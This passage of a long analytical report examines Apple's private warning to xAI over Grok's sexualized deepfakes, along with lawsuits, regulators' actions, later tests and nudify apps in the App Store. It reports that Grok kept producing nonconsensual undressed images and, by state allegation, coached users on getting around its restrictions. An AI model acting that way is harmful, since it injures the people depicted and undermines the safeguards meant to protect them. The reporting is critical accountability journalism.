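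According to iDrop News, Apple said it contacted the two teams after it "saw news coverage of the scandal". 9to5Mac attributes those words to NBC News's report, which seems more likely, since Apple would hardly have called the affair a scandal when defending itself.

The word "next" is the best evidence in Apple's quoted words for two rejections. Apple wrote that it reviewed "the next submissions made by the developers" and then rejected Grok's, which suggests that it had already dealt with an earlier submission. That could well have been the first Grok update in 9to5Mac's account. But MacRumors and PhoneArena both report that Apple had also told the developers to submit moderation plans, so the next submissions could have been the first new versions of the apps after those plans.

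Apple therefore rejected Grok at least once, and twice according to the more detailed accounts. There may have been more rejections, because Apple mentions "further engagement and changes" before the approval without saying how many versions that took. Each extra rejection would make Apple look more persistent, but it would also mean that Apple had another chance to remove the app and chose to keep negotiating.

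### When it happened

None of the steps has a published date. The rush of requests to @Grok began in the last days of December, and by 30 January Apple could report that it had approved a new version of Grok, so the whole exchange took about a month at most. Any delay by the Grok developer, which heise online criticised as slow, happened within that month, as did at least one rejection and a second attempt.

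The most useful detail missing from the public record is the date Apple first contacted xAI. If Apple approached xAI before the senators wrote on 9 January, it was already enforcing its rules when they accused it of ignoring them. If it waited until afterwards, their letter may have been one of the complaints that prompted it to act. MacRumors calls Apple "the instigator" of the restrictions xAI announced in January. Whether that is right also depends on the date, because X introduced its paywall on 8 January, and Apple could have prompted that only if it had contacted xAI by then.

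The date of the final approval might explain why Apple answered late. If Apple had approved Grok before the senators' deadline of 23 January, it could have sent much the same letter on time. If it approved Grok in the last week of the month, a reply on time would have had to describe an app that was still breaking the rules and still in the store. Apple may have waited until it could report a result. It may equally have been slow for an ordinary reason such as legal review.

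The dates would also show how long Apple knowingly left each app in breach. Three weeks would be much harder to defend than a few days, which would look like a normal round of App Review.

### What Apple tested and what it accepted

Apple's published statements include its conclusions about the two apps but not how it reached them. Its reviewers presumably tried the image tools, but they could also have relied largely on the developers' descriptions of what had changed. If they did run tests, the results would have depended heavily on their prompts, because requests for nudity would have been refused more often than requests for a bikini.

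For X, it also mattered where in the app the reviewers looked. Apple's judgment that X had "substantially resolved its violations" is easy to understand if it meant @Grok's public replies, where the abuse had fallen sharply, but more doubtful if it covered everything an X user could do with Grok, including in the private Grok tab, which the paywall had left open.

The changes Apple demanded are also unclear. All the outlets agree that it wanted a plan for better moderation, but neither the plan nor any list of required fixes is public. heise online reports that xAI promised Apple limits on image editing and stronger access controls. If that is right, it is the only public detail of what xAI offered. But these measures closely resemble the restrictions that xAI announced in January, and heise online may have combined the two. The Next Web and 9to5Mac more cautiously treat the letter as part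 of the explanation for the public changes, which is their inference and not a statement by Apple.

Apple wrote that X had substantially resolved its violations, but that Grok had "substantially improved". Most of the coverage passed over this difference, but an app can improve a great deal and still break a rule. Apple does not say in the published extract that Grok complied with the guidelines when Apple approved the new version. The difference may just be loose drafting, and the extract has a gap just before the sentence about Grok's improvement, so the missing text could contain a clearer finding. But if the wording was deliberate, Apple approved Grok under a lower standard than the one it applied to X.

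It is also unclear what Apple measured the improvement against. Grok's safeguards were so weak in early January that even a modest filter would have been a substantial improvement. 9to5Mac notes that NBC News documented dozens of new cases in the month before the letter became public, so either Apple didn't require the abuse to stop altogether or the fix didn't last.

### xAI's response

xAI did not address Apple's account in the statement it gave after the letter became public. According to The Next Web, it told NBC News that it "strictly prohibits users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from undressing real people with its tools. MacRumors found a longer version that X had posted on its own platform. It lists xAI's safeguards, which include monitoring of public use, analysis of attempts to get around the rules, prompt filters and frequent updates to the model.

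The statement mostly describes what xAI forbids its users to do and the systems it has for catching users who break the rules. It gives no figures on how well those systems work. The word "explicit" arguably excludes the bikini and underwear pictures that were typical of X. The ban on undressing real people should cover those, depending on how xAI interprets it.

The published statement neither confirms nor denies that Apple rejected Grok or threatened to remove it. The lack of a denial is weak evidence for Apple's account, because xAI was already suing Apple and could have embarrassed it by exposing an invented or exaggerated threat. Apple would also have been reckless to tell three senators about rejections that xAI's own records could disprove.

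So Apple probably did reject Grok and give the warning. Its assessments deserve more caution, because Apple was defending itself to senators who had accused it of doing nothing, and it chose what to tell them. ICEBlock's developer published the messages Apple sent him, but no one has published Apple's messages to xAI. Without them, there is no way to check whether Grok had improved as much as Apple claimed.

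## Did the private warning answer the critics?

Apple's letter disproved the simplest complaint of January, that Apple had done nothing, but strengthened several others. Until mid-April, the public knew only that Apple had kept both apps in its store, had answered nobody and was listing them near the top of its charts. NBC News' *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* then revealed that Apple had found that both apps broke its rules and had pressed for changes while continuing to distribute them.

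### Which January complaints survived

In January, Senator Ron Wyden's office contrasted the two companies' "failure to act" over Grok with their speed in removing other apps. By 30 January, Apple had acted, rejecting at least one version of Grok and threatening to remove the app. The criticism may still have been accurate when the senators wrote, since the date of Apple's first contact with xAI is not public. Dan Moren's suspicion that Apple was hoping the story would fade also looks wrong, at least as an account of what its staff were doing.

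The private warning only partly answers the charge of cowardice. A company too frightened to cross Musk would not have rejected his chatbot while he was suing it. But Apple confronted him only in private, and its critics wanted it to say openly that X and Grok had broken its rules. Apple still had not spoken publicly about the matter when The Verge covered the letter in April, according to Hart in *Grok’s sexual deepfakes almost got it banned from Apple’s App Store. Almost*.

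What Apple wrote to the senators most strengthened the critics' argument about the rules. It said that X had "violations" to resolve, and it found Grok out of compliance even after xAI had made changes. In January, someone defending Apple could have argued that the rules didn't clearly cover X, since a fake bikini picture isn't explicit and most people use X for other things, but Apple didn't argue this to the senators. Its finding confirms that there were violations, though it doesn't go quite as far as Hart, who called them "flagrant and unambiguous".

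It also ruled out the most innocent explanation for why Apple treated Grok differently from ICEBlock, which was that its reviewers had looked at Grok and found no violation. Apple decided that both developers had broken its rules, but gave ICEBlock's developer no chance to make changes and Grok's at least two. iDrop News, which thought Apple was entitled to remove ICEBlock, wrote that the removal had set "a very low bar" for harm and that Grok had easily cleared it.

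The private warning also makes the complaint about the charts worse for Apple. Manton Reece had asked only that Apple stop recommending the apps. Grok ranked third among free apps around 11 January, and we don't know whether Apple had already found that it broke the rules. If so, Apple was recommending the app to new users while telling its developer about the violation. The published sentences from the letter don't mention the charts.

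The private warning gives some support to Apple's claim that the App Store is safer than the open web. Apple demanded a moderation plan from xAI and rejected a version it thought inadequate. No browser maker could have done the same with Grok's website. But Apple contacted the developers after complaints and news coverage, so its own review had not caught the problem. A reader commenting at MacRumors argued that Apple is free to stop judging what apps contain, but that it should then stop testifying in court that this judgment is the reason it needs a closed store.

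### Reactions in April

Some commentators complained in April that Apple had stopped at a warning. MacTech (2026) wrote, "Sadly, the tech giant didn't remove the app." One MacRumors reader wrote that Apple should have followed through because people could still make the same kinds of pictures with Grok.

Apple's letter gives a literal answer to this complaint. The threat was conditional, and Apple decided that Grok had improved enough to stay. But that explains only the period after Apple approved the new version. Before then, people could still download the app even though Apple had already rejected one attempted fix, and the version they got may have been worse than the one Apple had just rejected.

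Other writers objected more to the secrecy. PhoneArena's reporter gave Apple some credit for pushing back but thought that keeping quiet until the letter came out looked "more like damage control than accountability". The same article is only partly right to credit the senators with forcing the information into the open. Their questions prompted Apple's reply, but the senators did not release it, and the public learned of it from NBC News ten weeks later. If it was wrong to leave people uninformed during those weeks, the senators share some of the blame.

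MacDailyNews largely took Apple's side. It argued that removing apps is a blunt remedy that concentrates power in the companies running the stores, and it attributed much of the outrage at Grok to Musk's profile and politics. Musk's fame did help the story spread, but @Grok was also posting far more of this material than the leading undressing websites, and doing so in public, so it would have attracted attention under any owner.

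### The case for private pressure

Removing the apps would not have affected most of the people making the images, because they already had X or Grok on their phones or used the website. If xAI changes Grok on its own servers, the change can reach every user at once, including those on Android and the web. It also protects people in the photographs who have never owned an iPhone. This is a good reason for Apple to seek a fix, but a weaker reason to seek it privately, because Apple can also remove an app and require a fix before restoring it.

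Removal is a blunt measure, which matters more for X than for Grok because so many people use X for ordinary purposes. If X had "substantially resolved its violations" by the second round of review, as Apple's letter says, removing it in early January would have cut off new users over a problem that took at most a few weeks to reduce to a level Apple would accept. This argument is less persuasive to anyone who doubts Apple's judgment of X.

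A public threat might also have gone badly with Musk in particular. In November 2022, a month after he bought Twitter, he told his followers that Apple had threatened to withhold the app from its store and would not say why. He presented it as a fight over free speech. Two days later he met Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and announced that it had been a misunderstanding. One episode isn't much to go on, but it involved the same two men and the same app, and a private conversation ended it. In January 2026 a private warning likewise let xAI present its new restrictions as its own decision. Musk had told his audience that his critics wanted censorship, and a public ultimatum would have required him to back down in front of them.

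### What the secrecy cost

Someone who installed Grok in mid-January could not have known that Apple considered it in breach of its rules, or might soon do so. Neither could a parent deciding whether a teenager could have it, or a woman wondering whether to take her photos off X. Apple could have warned them without removing any app, by publishing one sentence confirming that it had found violations and was waiting for changes.

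Secrecy also makes it impossible to check whether Apple treats developers alike. Cook told Congress in 2020 that its rules "apply evenly to everyone". A MacRumors reader quoted that line in April, sure that Apple would have pulled a small developer's app first and asked for the fix afterwards. That may well be true, but ICEBlock is only one example of it. Apple publishes yearly totals of rejections and removals but no record of individual cases, and a small developer who was treated as patiently as xAI would have had little reason to publicize it.

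A private warning can change the behaviour of the company that receives it, but it can't deter developers who don't hear about it. PhoneArena pointed out that more and more apps are adding image generators. Their developers saw Grok publicly generate images of strangers undressed, climb the charts and stay in the App Store. Unless Apple was also warning them privately, they could reasonably have concluded that it would tolerate such images.

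A private warning is also easier to ignore if it has no deadline. Apple had previously given another social network a deadline, but none is publicly known for Grok.

### Tumblr and Parler

Apple removed Tumblr from the App Store on 16 November 2018. Users could see that the app was gone, but they didn't learn why for several days, until Tumblr said that a routine audit had found child sexual abuse material on its platform. The images were not yet in the industry database that Tumblr used to screen uploads. On 3 December Tumblr announced that it would ban adult content, and the app was back in the store by mid-December.

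Tumblr's case is good evidence that Apple can remove a general platform and still get it to change. Tumblr was out of the App Store for about four weeks, and the rules it adopted applied on its website and on Android as well as on the iPhone. Apple's action may not have been the only cause, since Tumblr's owner, Verizon, also had to consider advertisers, but the removal must have made the matter urgent.

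The Tumblr case also shows that removal can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Tumblr banned most lawful nudity along with the illegal images, and its automatic filters flagged a good deal of harmless material. Artists, sex workers and many gay and transgender users lost a place where they had been posting legally for years. A company that badly needs to get back into the App Store will tend to remove too much, because Apple will reject it again if it removes too little. xAI would have had an easier fix than Tumblr, because it could have switched off the editing of photos of real people and left the rest of X alone.

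Tumblr had actual child abuse images on its service, while most of Grok's output showed adults. However, the Internet Watch Foundation had also reported criminal imagery of children apparently made with Grok. Apple would have been entitled to verify that report before acting. If Apple did confirm it, it is hard to see why the company treated Grok more gently than Tumblr.

Parler is the closer comparison. It was a small social network popular with supporters of President Trump, and some of its users had called for violence around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days after the attack, Apple told Parler in a private email that it had received complaints about the app and gave it 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation. BuzzFeed News obtained the email and reported on it the same day. Apple judged Parler's response inadequate and removed the app on 9 January, saying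 publicly that Parler had not dealt with threats to people's safety.

Apple began in almost the same way with Parler as it later did with X and Grok. It received complaints, contacted the developer and demanded a moderation plan. Apple gave Parler 24 hours and enforced the deadline when the response was inadequate. It set no known deadline for Grok, and when a version was inadequate, it asked for another. The guidelines gave Apple the same choices in both cases, so it is hard to attribute the difference to them.

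Some of the difference between Apple's treatment of Parler and Grok is defensible. Apple feared further violence before the presidential inauguration on 20 January 2021, so a day's delay could have mattered more than usual. Parler's chief executive had also said publicly that he didn't feel responsible for what had happened, whereas xAI was at least submitting changes. Google had already suspended Parler when Apple acted, and Amazon stopped hosting it soon afterwards, which took the service offline. In 2026 Google kept Grok in its store, so if Apple had removed it, Musk would have had only Apple to attack.

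The urgency argument is weaker than it first looks, though, because each day of delay in the Grok crisis had victims too. At its height, strangers were using Grok to undress thousands of people an hour in images. Those people were not in danger of being killed, but they were already being harmed, while the violence Apple feared from Parler's users was a risk.

Parler's return complicates the argument that a fix reaches every user. Apple rejected a revised version, then told two Republican lawmakers in April 2021 that it had approved another after long discussions. The app came back in May, four months after its removal. To meet Apple's demands, Parler hid posts that its system had labelled as hateful from iPhone users, but people on other devices could still choose to see them. xAI could likewise have restricted Grok's iPhone app and left the website as it was. To prevent this, Apple would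 have to ask for changes to the whole service, whether publicly or privately, and it has little power to enforce them outside the iPhone app.

Both companies changed their moderation and came back, though Parler took months and had also lost its hosting, so neither case supports the fear that removal ends cooperation. The cases also don't suggest that Apple should have removed X on the first day, since Parler got a warning first. Approaching xAI privately was a sensible way to begin. Apple's decision is much harder to defend after it had reviewed a new version of Grok and found that it still broke the rules, because Apple had its own precedent for setting a firm deadline.

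### Why Apple may have held back

All the explanations for why Apple chose a warning over removal are conjecture. The published part of the letter gives Apple's conclusions about the apps but no reason for that choice, and nobody from inside the company has explained it.

The critics' favourite explanation is political. John Gruber thought in January that Apple feared Trump. The letter is consistent with some fear, because a company worried about retaliation might well enforce its rules where the president and his allies wouldn't notice. But it doesn't fit the claim that Apple was too afraid to act against Musk at all.

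Apple removed Parler when Trump had eleven days left in office, and it removed ICEBlock when his Justice Department asked. In both cases, and in keeping Grok, Apple did what those in power or about to take it would probably have preferred. This pattern justifies only suspicion, since it rests on three cases that people remember because they were political, and Apple could also point to deadly violence shortly before both removals.

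**Money** is a weaker explanation. Hart noted that Apple and Google both profit from having X and Grok in their stores. But Apple's share of the apps' subscription revenue is tiny compared with its total sales, and if Apple had cared mainly about that income, it would hardly have risked it by rejecting Grok.

The lawsuit gave Apple a specific reason to be careful about the steps its critics wanted. It began as a quarrel over the App Store's recommendations. In August 2025 Musk publicly asked why Apple refused to put X or Grok in its "Must Have" section and whether it was playing politics, and he threatened to sue. Apple replied that its store was "fair and free of bias", as Fortune's *Musk says he’s suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025) reported. Lopatto, in *Elon Musk’s gangster tech regulation comes for Apple*, described the threat as Musk seeking another return on his investment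 in American politics.

X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They sought billions of dollars over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). They argued that the two companies had conspired to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots and had shut out rivals such as Grok. Apple and OpenAI denied this and said their arrangement had never been exclusive.

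The case was therefore five months old when the senators asked Apple to remove Grok. Had Apple done so, Musk's lawyers could have told a jury that Apple had banned a competitor of its partner. Even Reece's modest suggestion of taking Grok off the charts was risky, because it would have looked like the bias Musk had complained about. The images would have given Apple a good defense, and a company doesn't lose the right to enforce its rules because a developer is suing it. But a lawyer could easily have recommended a written warning, a review and a second chance, which would look better in court than a sudden removal.

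If so, the lawsuit gave Apple a reason to follow its procedure strictly and say nothing in public, but no reason to let a known violation continue without a deadline.

Apple's part of the case has since ended. On 14 September 2026 X and xAI, by then a division of SpaceX called SpaceXAI, asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring them again. Judge Mark Pittman agreed the same day, according to Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) noted that the companies did not say in the request whether they had settled, but it soon emerged that they had.

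OpenAI, still a defendant, demanded to see the agreement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining claims. Pittman ordered the companies to give him a copy to read privately, Law360 reported in *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. The court then refused the request because the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

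There is no evidence that Apple's gentle treatment of Grok was part of a bargain over the settlement, and the dates make one unlikely. Apple had approved the revised Grok by 30 January, more than seven months before the settlement. A better explanation for the settlement may be that Apple had fallen out with OpenAI. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026), so by September Apple and Musk had a common opponent. This is also conjecture. The terms remain confidential and could in principle include something about how Apple treats Grok in its store.

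Musk's companies are still suing OpenAI, and a jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The trial may reveal more about Apple's dealings with OpenAI, but it is less likely to show why Apple kept Grok in the App Store in January, because the claims concern competition between chatbots, not the images Grok made.

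## Did Grok change, and was Apple's threat the cause?

Grok changed in 2026, though not completely. By mid-January, strangers were using it to undress far fewer women in public replies on X, and by April the overall volume of these images had dropped well below its January peak. But journalists kept finding new cases, and in November two US states alleged that Grok could still make such images.

Apple's warning probably contributed to the changes in the Grok app. It is less likely to have been the main cause of the changes on X, because in the same weeks three countries blocked Grok and several governments began investigating it. Without dates for Apple's steps, nobody outside the companies can be sure of either.

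### What xAI restricted

After X's first restriction, the @Grok paywall of 8 to 9 January, free users could still use X's "Edit image" feature and Grok's own app and website. The paywall may have deterred some people, because a paying account is easier to trace to a real person, but it did not check whether the woman in the photo consented.

On 14 January, X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop @Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The measures covered bikinis and underwear as well as nudity. But they applied to the @Grok account, while the most explicit material came from Grok's app and website. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero", although the Internet Watch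 Foundation had reported criminal imagery of children six days earlier.

X also said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The filter presumably depends on where the user is, not where the woman in the photo lives, so a user in a country without such a law could still target someone in Britain.

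The laws were also changing. On 12 January the British government said a law making it an offence to create such images with AI would come into force that week. Canadian MPs did not amend a bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images until the spring. They rejected a proposal to add pictures of people in transparent swimwear or covered in blood or bruises, although users had been asking Grok for similar images in January.

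By 19 March, xAI had also put Grok Imagine behind a subscription in the Grok app and on the website. This closed the largest gap in January's paywall, though subscribers could still use the tool. At about the same time, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over sexual images that a Grok user had made from photos of them. The lawsuit may have had nothing to do with the change, since generating images and video is expensive and xAI may simply have wanted the revenue.

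### What later tests found

CBS News reported on 26 January that Grok would still undress people in images for verified users on X and for users of Grok's app and website. X had announced its limits on image editing twelve days earlier.

Four days later Apple told the senators that it had approved a "substantially improved" Grok app. If Apple approved that version before CBS News ran its test, the improved app may still have been undressing people. If Apple approved it afterward, it did so within days of a published report that Grok had failed the test. Apple's statement and the test result could both be accurate, because xAI can change Grok's behavior on its own servers without sending Apple a new version. But the test makes it harder to believe that Apple had required the abuse to stop.

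Reuters found that Grok made sexualized images even when users said the person pictured had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is worse than failing to catch an ambiguous request, because the users had stated the reason to refuse. The article appeared in October but gives no date for the finding, so it doesn't show how Grok behaved that month.

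NBC News documented dozens of cases from roughly mid-March to mid-April, almost all after xAI had extended the paywall. The volume had fallen significantly since January, according to 9to5Mac's summary, but some users were still getting around the restrictions to make pictures of women in towels, sports bras and tight costumes. These were milder than the early January pictures of women in transparent underwear, so the filters had probably improved, but the women still hadn't agreed to the pictures.

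On 11 June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. Hosting is a separate problem from generation. A picture made in January stays online until someone removes it, so victims can remain exposed even after a company completely fixes its image generator.

On the same day, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The Commissioner criticized the companies for launching the tool without proper safeguards. That criticism is stronger evidence of problems at launch than of how Grok was behaving by June.

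NBC News collected examples, so its dozens of cases can't be compared with January's estimates of the total. The best measurement of the decline is still AI Forensics' from mid-January, which covers only public posts on X. The number of deepfakes people make privately in the Grok app could have fallen by less, or hardly at all.

### The position in December 2026

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and the SpaceX subsidiary formerly called xAI on 23 November, but did not sue Apple. They were the first states to sue SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

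Both suits rely on consumer protection law, which lets the states challenge what the companies told the public about Grok's safeguards as well as what Grok produced. Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and hiding known risks. Virginia wants up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). The total would depend heavily on whether a court counted each misled user, each image or each misleading statement as a violation. The states are also asking courts to prohibit the practices and make the companies return illegal profits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

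Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from other chatbots and increase profits. Oregon's complaint, as Silverman describes it, alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on requests and results, independent evaluation, monitoring of how users got around the rules, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) before release. xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, and would have struggled to do all this.

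The rise in X and xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation is weaker evidence of poor safeguards than Oregon suggests. The companies sent the US national tip line 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, but these cover suspected exploitation of every kind on X, not only Grok's images. A company that starts looking harder will also report more. A more damaging allegation is that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onwards were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

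Oregon also says that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate identified were still public on X at least a week later. That is about 30 of 101 images, too few for a precise estimate of how well X removes such material, but any reasonable system should have caught them.

The company replied that it had "acted promptly" when people misused Grok Imagine, and that it now checks every request before generating an image and every result afterwards. The first claim is hard to accept, because two weeks passed between the surge of requests on 31 December and the limits on editing, and CBS News found those limits inadequate nearly two weeks after that. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the companies took weeks to get control, but that they had adopted a much more serious tone by November.

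The states dispute that the safeguards now work, alleging that users can still generate nonconsensual sexual images with Grok and even get advice from it on how to get around its restrictions. No court has ruled on this. Both sides could be partly right, because the company promises to refuse "explicit" images of real people, and many of the pictures NBC News described in the spring were not explicit.

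The companies face other lawsuits. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed against them in March under the city's own consumer protection law, seeks penalties and a court order. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over images of her, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said in October that its investigation of X had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its legal duties. By then Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, and had got the company to change its systems to block this. The News International reported that Ofcom would now concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles complaints.

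The European Commission, which announced its own investigation on 26 January, had not reached a decision by early December. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X has published three of these assessments, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of the old ones. In France, prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk failed to appear for a hearing in April.

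### What else was pressing xAI in January

Apple's steps happened during the busiest weeks of the scandal. The table shows them beside the other pressures on xAI.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 8–9 January | Three senators ask Apple and Google to remove the apps; Britain's prime minister raises the possibility of banning X | X limits @Grok's images to paying users |
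| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| 14 January | California announces an investigation | X announces limits on editing photos of real people |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok; California orders xAI to stop | |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block | xAI has promised to remove specific tools |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general write to xAI; Malaysia lifts its block | X has added safety measures |
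| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation | |
| Unknown, by 30 January | Apple demands a moderation plan, rejects Grok and warns that it could remove the app | xAI changes Grok and Apple approves it |
| 1 February | Indonesia lets Grok resume | |

Like Apple's threat, the three national blocks made access depend on changes to Grok, but the governments actually blocked it, and did so publicly. The Philippines restored access after five days, once xAI had committed to removing particular tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored it after twelve days, once X had added safety measures, and Indonesia after about three weeks.

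These short blocks show that xAI would make concessions to get Grok back into a market, but not that the concessions were sufficient. CBS News published its test five days after the Philippines lifted its block and three days after Malaysia did. Grok may have behaved differently in those countries, but the governments, like Apple, may have settled for a partial fix.

Ofcom had less immediate power. It called X's announcement of 14 January a "welcome development" and continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Before making a final decision, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. So in January, X had reason to fear a penalty, but only much later, and perhaps a ban if ministers lost patience.

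In the United States, eight senators wrote to X and other AI companies on 13 January to ask about nonconsensual "bikini" images, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). California announced its investigation on 14 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported, and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The letter gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. That deadline fell at about the time the Philippines accepted xAI's promises, and possibly while Apple was still reviewing Grok.

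A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, after X had announced its main restrictions, so their letter can't have caused those. They thought the restrictions didn't go far enough. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* quotes them as telling xAI that, having created the tools and let them run rampant, "you must do more than disable their use".

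The attorneys general asked how xAI would prevent new images, remove existing ones, act against the users who had made them, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts. KRMG's *OK AG, along with 34 others, sign letter* (2026) reports that they also wanted proof that the new safeguards worked and would last. WIRED's finding in June suggests that xAI had not fully met the demand to remove existing images. Oregon's attorney general signed the letter and sued ten months later.

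### What Apple's threat could have changed

Apple probably didn't cause the January paywall. It had asked for better moderation, which charging for a feature doesn't provide. X was also under other pressure by then. Ofcom had contacted it three days earlier, and newspapers around the world were already covering the story.

The country-by-country blocking looks like a response to governments. Apple's rules on sexual content don't vary with national law, so an app reviewer who objected to Grok's images would have had little reason to accept a filter that worked in Britain but not elsewhere. Apple also requires apps to obey local law, so it could have asked for such a filter, but ministers and regulators had a much more direct interest in one.

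The limits on editing real people are harder to attribute. Apple might have wanted such limits in a moderation plan, and 9to5Mac thought Apple's intervention helped explain them. They would equally have suited Ofcom, which had opened its investigation two days earlier, or the two governments that had just blocked Grok. California's investigation is an unlikely cause because it became public on the same day, and xAI probably needed more than a few hours to build and test the change.

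Apple has the best claim to have caused the later changes to the Grok app. xAI needed Apple's approval to release its update in the App Store, so Apple's rejection almost certainly affected what xAI submitted next. We don't know how large those changes were, or whether xAI was making them anyway. It had made promises to the Philippines, and possibly to California, at around the same time. The simplest approach would have been to build one set of restrictions and offer it to everyone who was complaining.

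Apple could also put pressure on the standalone Grok app, which it could reject within days in any country where it offered the app. Ofcom had no power to investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images, because British law did not cover images that a chatbot makes for a user in private, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Apple's threat is therefore more likely to have mattered for the app than for X.

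The order of the improvements fits this view. Public abuse on X fell first, while the Grok app stayed open and Apple still found it in breach. If Apple had been the main force behind all the changes, the two apps might have improved together, since it had approached both teams. Public pressure was strongest on X, where victims, journalists and regulators could see the images. The order is only suggestive evidence, because X may also have been easier to fix.

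The wider paywall in March came well after Apple approved the revised Grok app. Nothing public suggests that Apple raised the matter again, though it could have.

Apple's threat may also have mattered because it added to the pressure from governments. A company can wait out one regulator or do without one national market for a while, but it is harder to resist several governments while also risking its main route to iPhone users. If so, Apple's threat may not have had a separate effect. xAI might have made most of the same changes without it, but later or with less attention to the app.

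### Records that could settle the question

Apple's dated messages to xAI would be the most useful record. They would show whether Apple made contact before the paywall, whether it asked for the limits X announced on 14 January, and what it objected to in each rejected version. The App Store's public version history can't replace them because it lists only the versions Apple approved.

xAI's own records of when it changed Grok's filters would help to test Apple's influence directly. If xAI tightened the iPhone app before the Android app and the website, or tightened only the iPhone app, Apple would be the likely cause. If it changed all three at the same moment, any of the pressures could explain it. Internal messages about why engineers made each change would be better still, as would the text of xAI's promises to the Philippines and Malaysia.

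Some authorities could obtain parts of this. Ofcom can fine companies that don't answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time, though its investigation covers X, not the Grok app. Oregon, Virginia and Baltimore could demand documents from the companies if their cases proceed. X and xAI's lawsuit against Apple might also have revealed the messages, but they dropped their claims in September. The three senators could help much sooner by publishing Apple's full letter, which may contain dates that NBC News did not quote.

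## How well has Apple kept out other apps that undress people?

Apple has not kept them out very well, judging by what outside researchers found in 2026. Nudify apps make a clothed person in a photo appear nude or nearly nude, and Apple says it has long banned them. Yet in three studies, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) found dozens of them in the App Store, and a later investigation traced a network of apps that hid such tools behind ordinary ones. Apple had approved every app that researchers and journalists reported to it, and it removed most of them after the reports.

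The studies don't show what share of nudify apps Apple stops. They count only the ones that got into the store, and Apple did not say in its replies how many others it had rejected.

These apps are still a useful comparison with Grok because most of their developers are obscure, so Apple had little to fear from removing them. If Apple had kept X and Grok in its store in January only because it feared Musk or Trump, the store should have been nearly free of these other apps.

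### Dozens of apps in January

The Tech Transparency Project published its first study on 27 January, three days before Apple wrote to the senators about Grok. The researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", then tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. If an app edited photos or turned them into videos, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they tried to put a clothed woman's face on a naked body.

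They found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people, all available on 21 January. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps.

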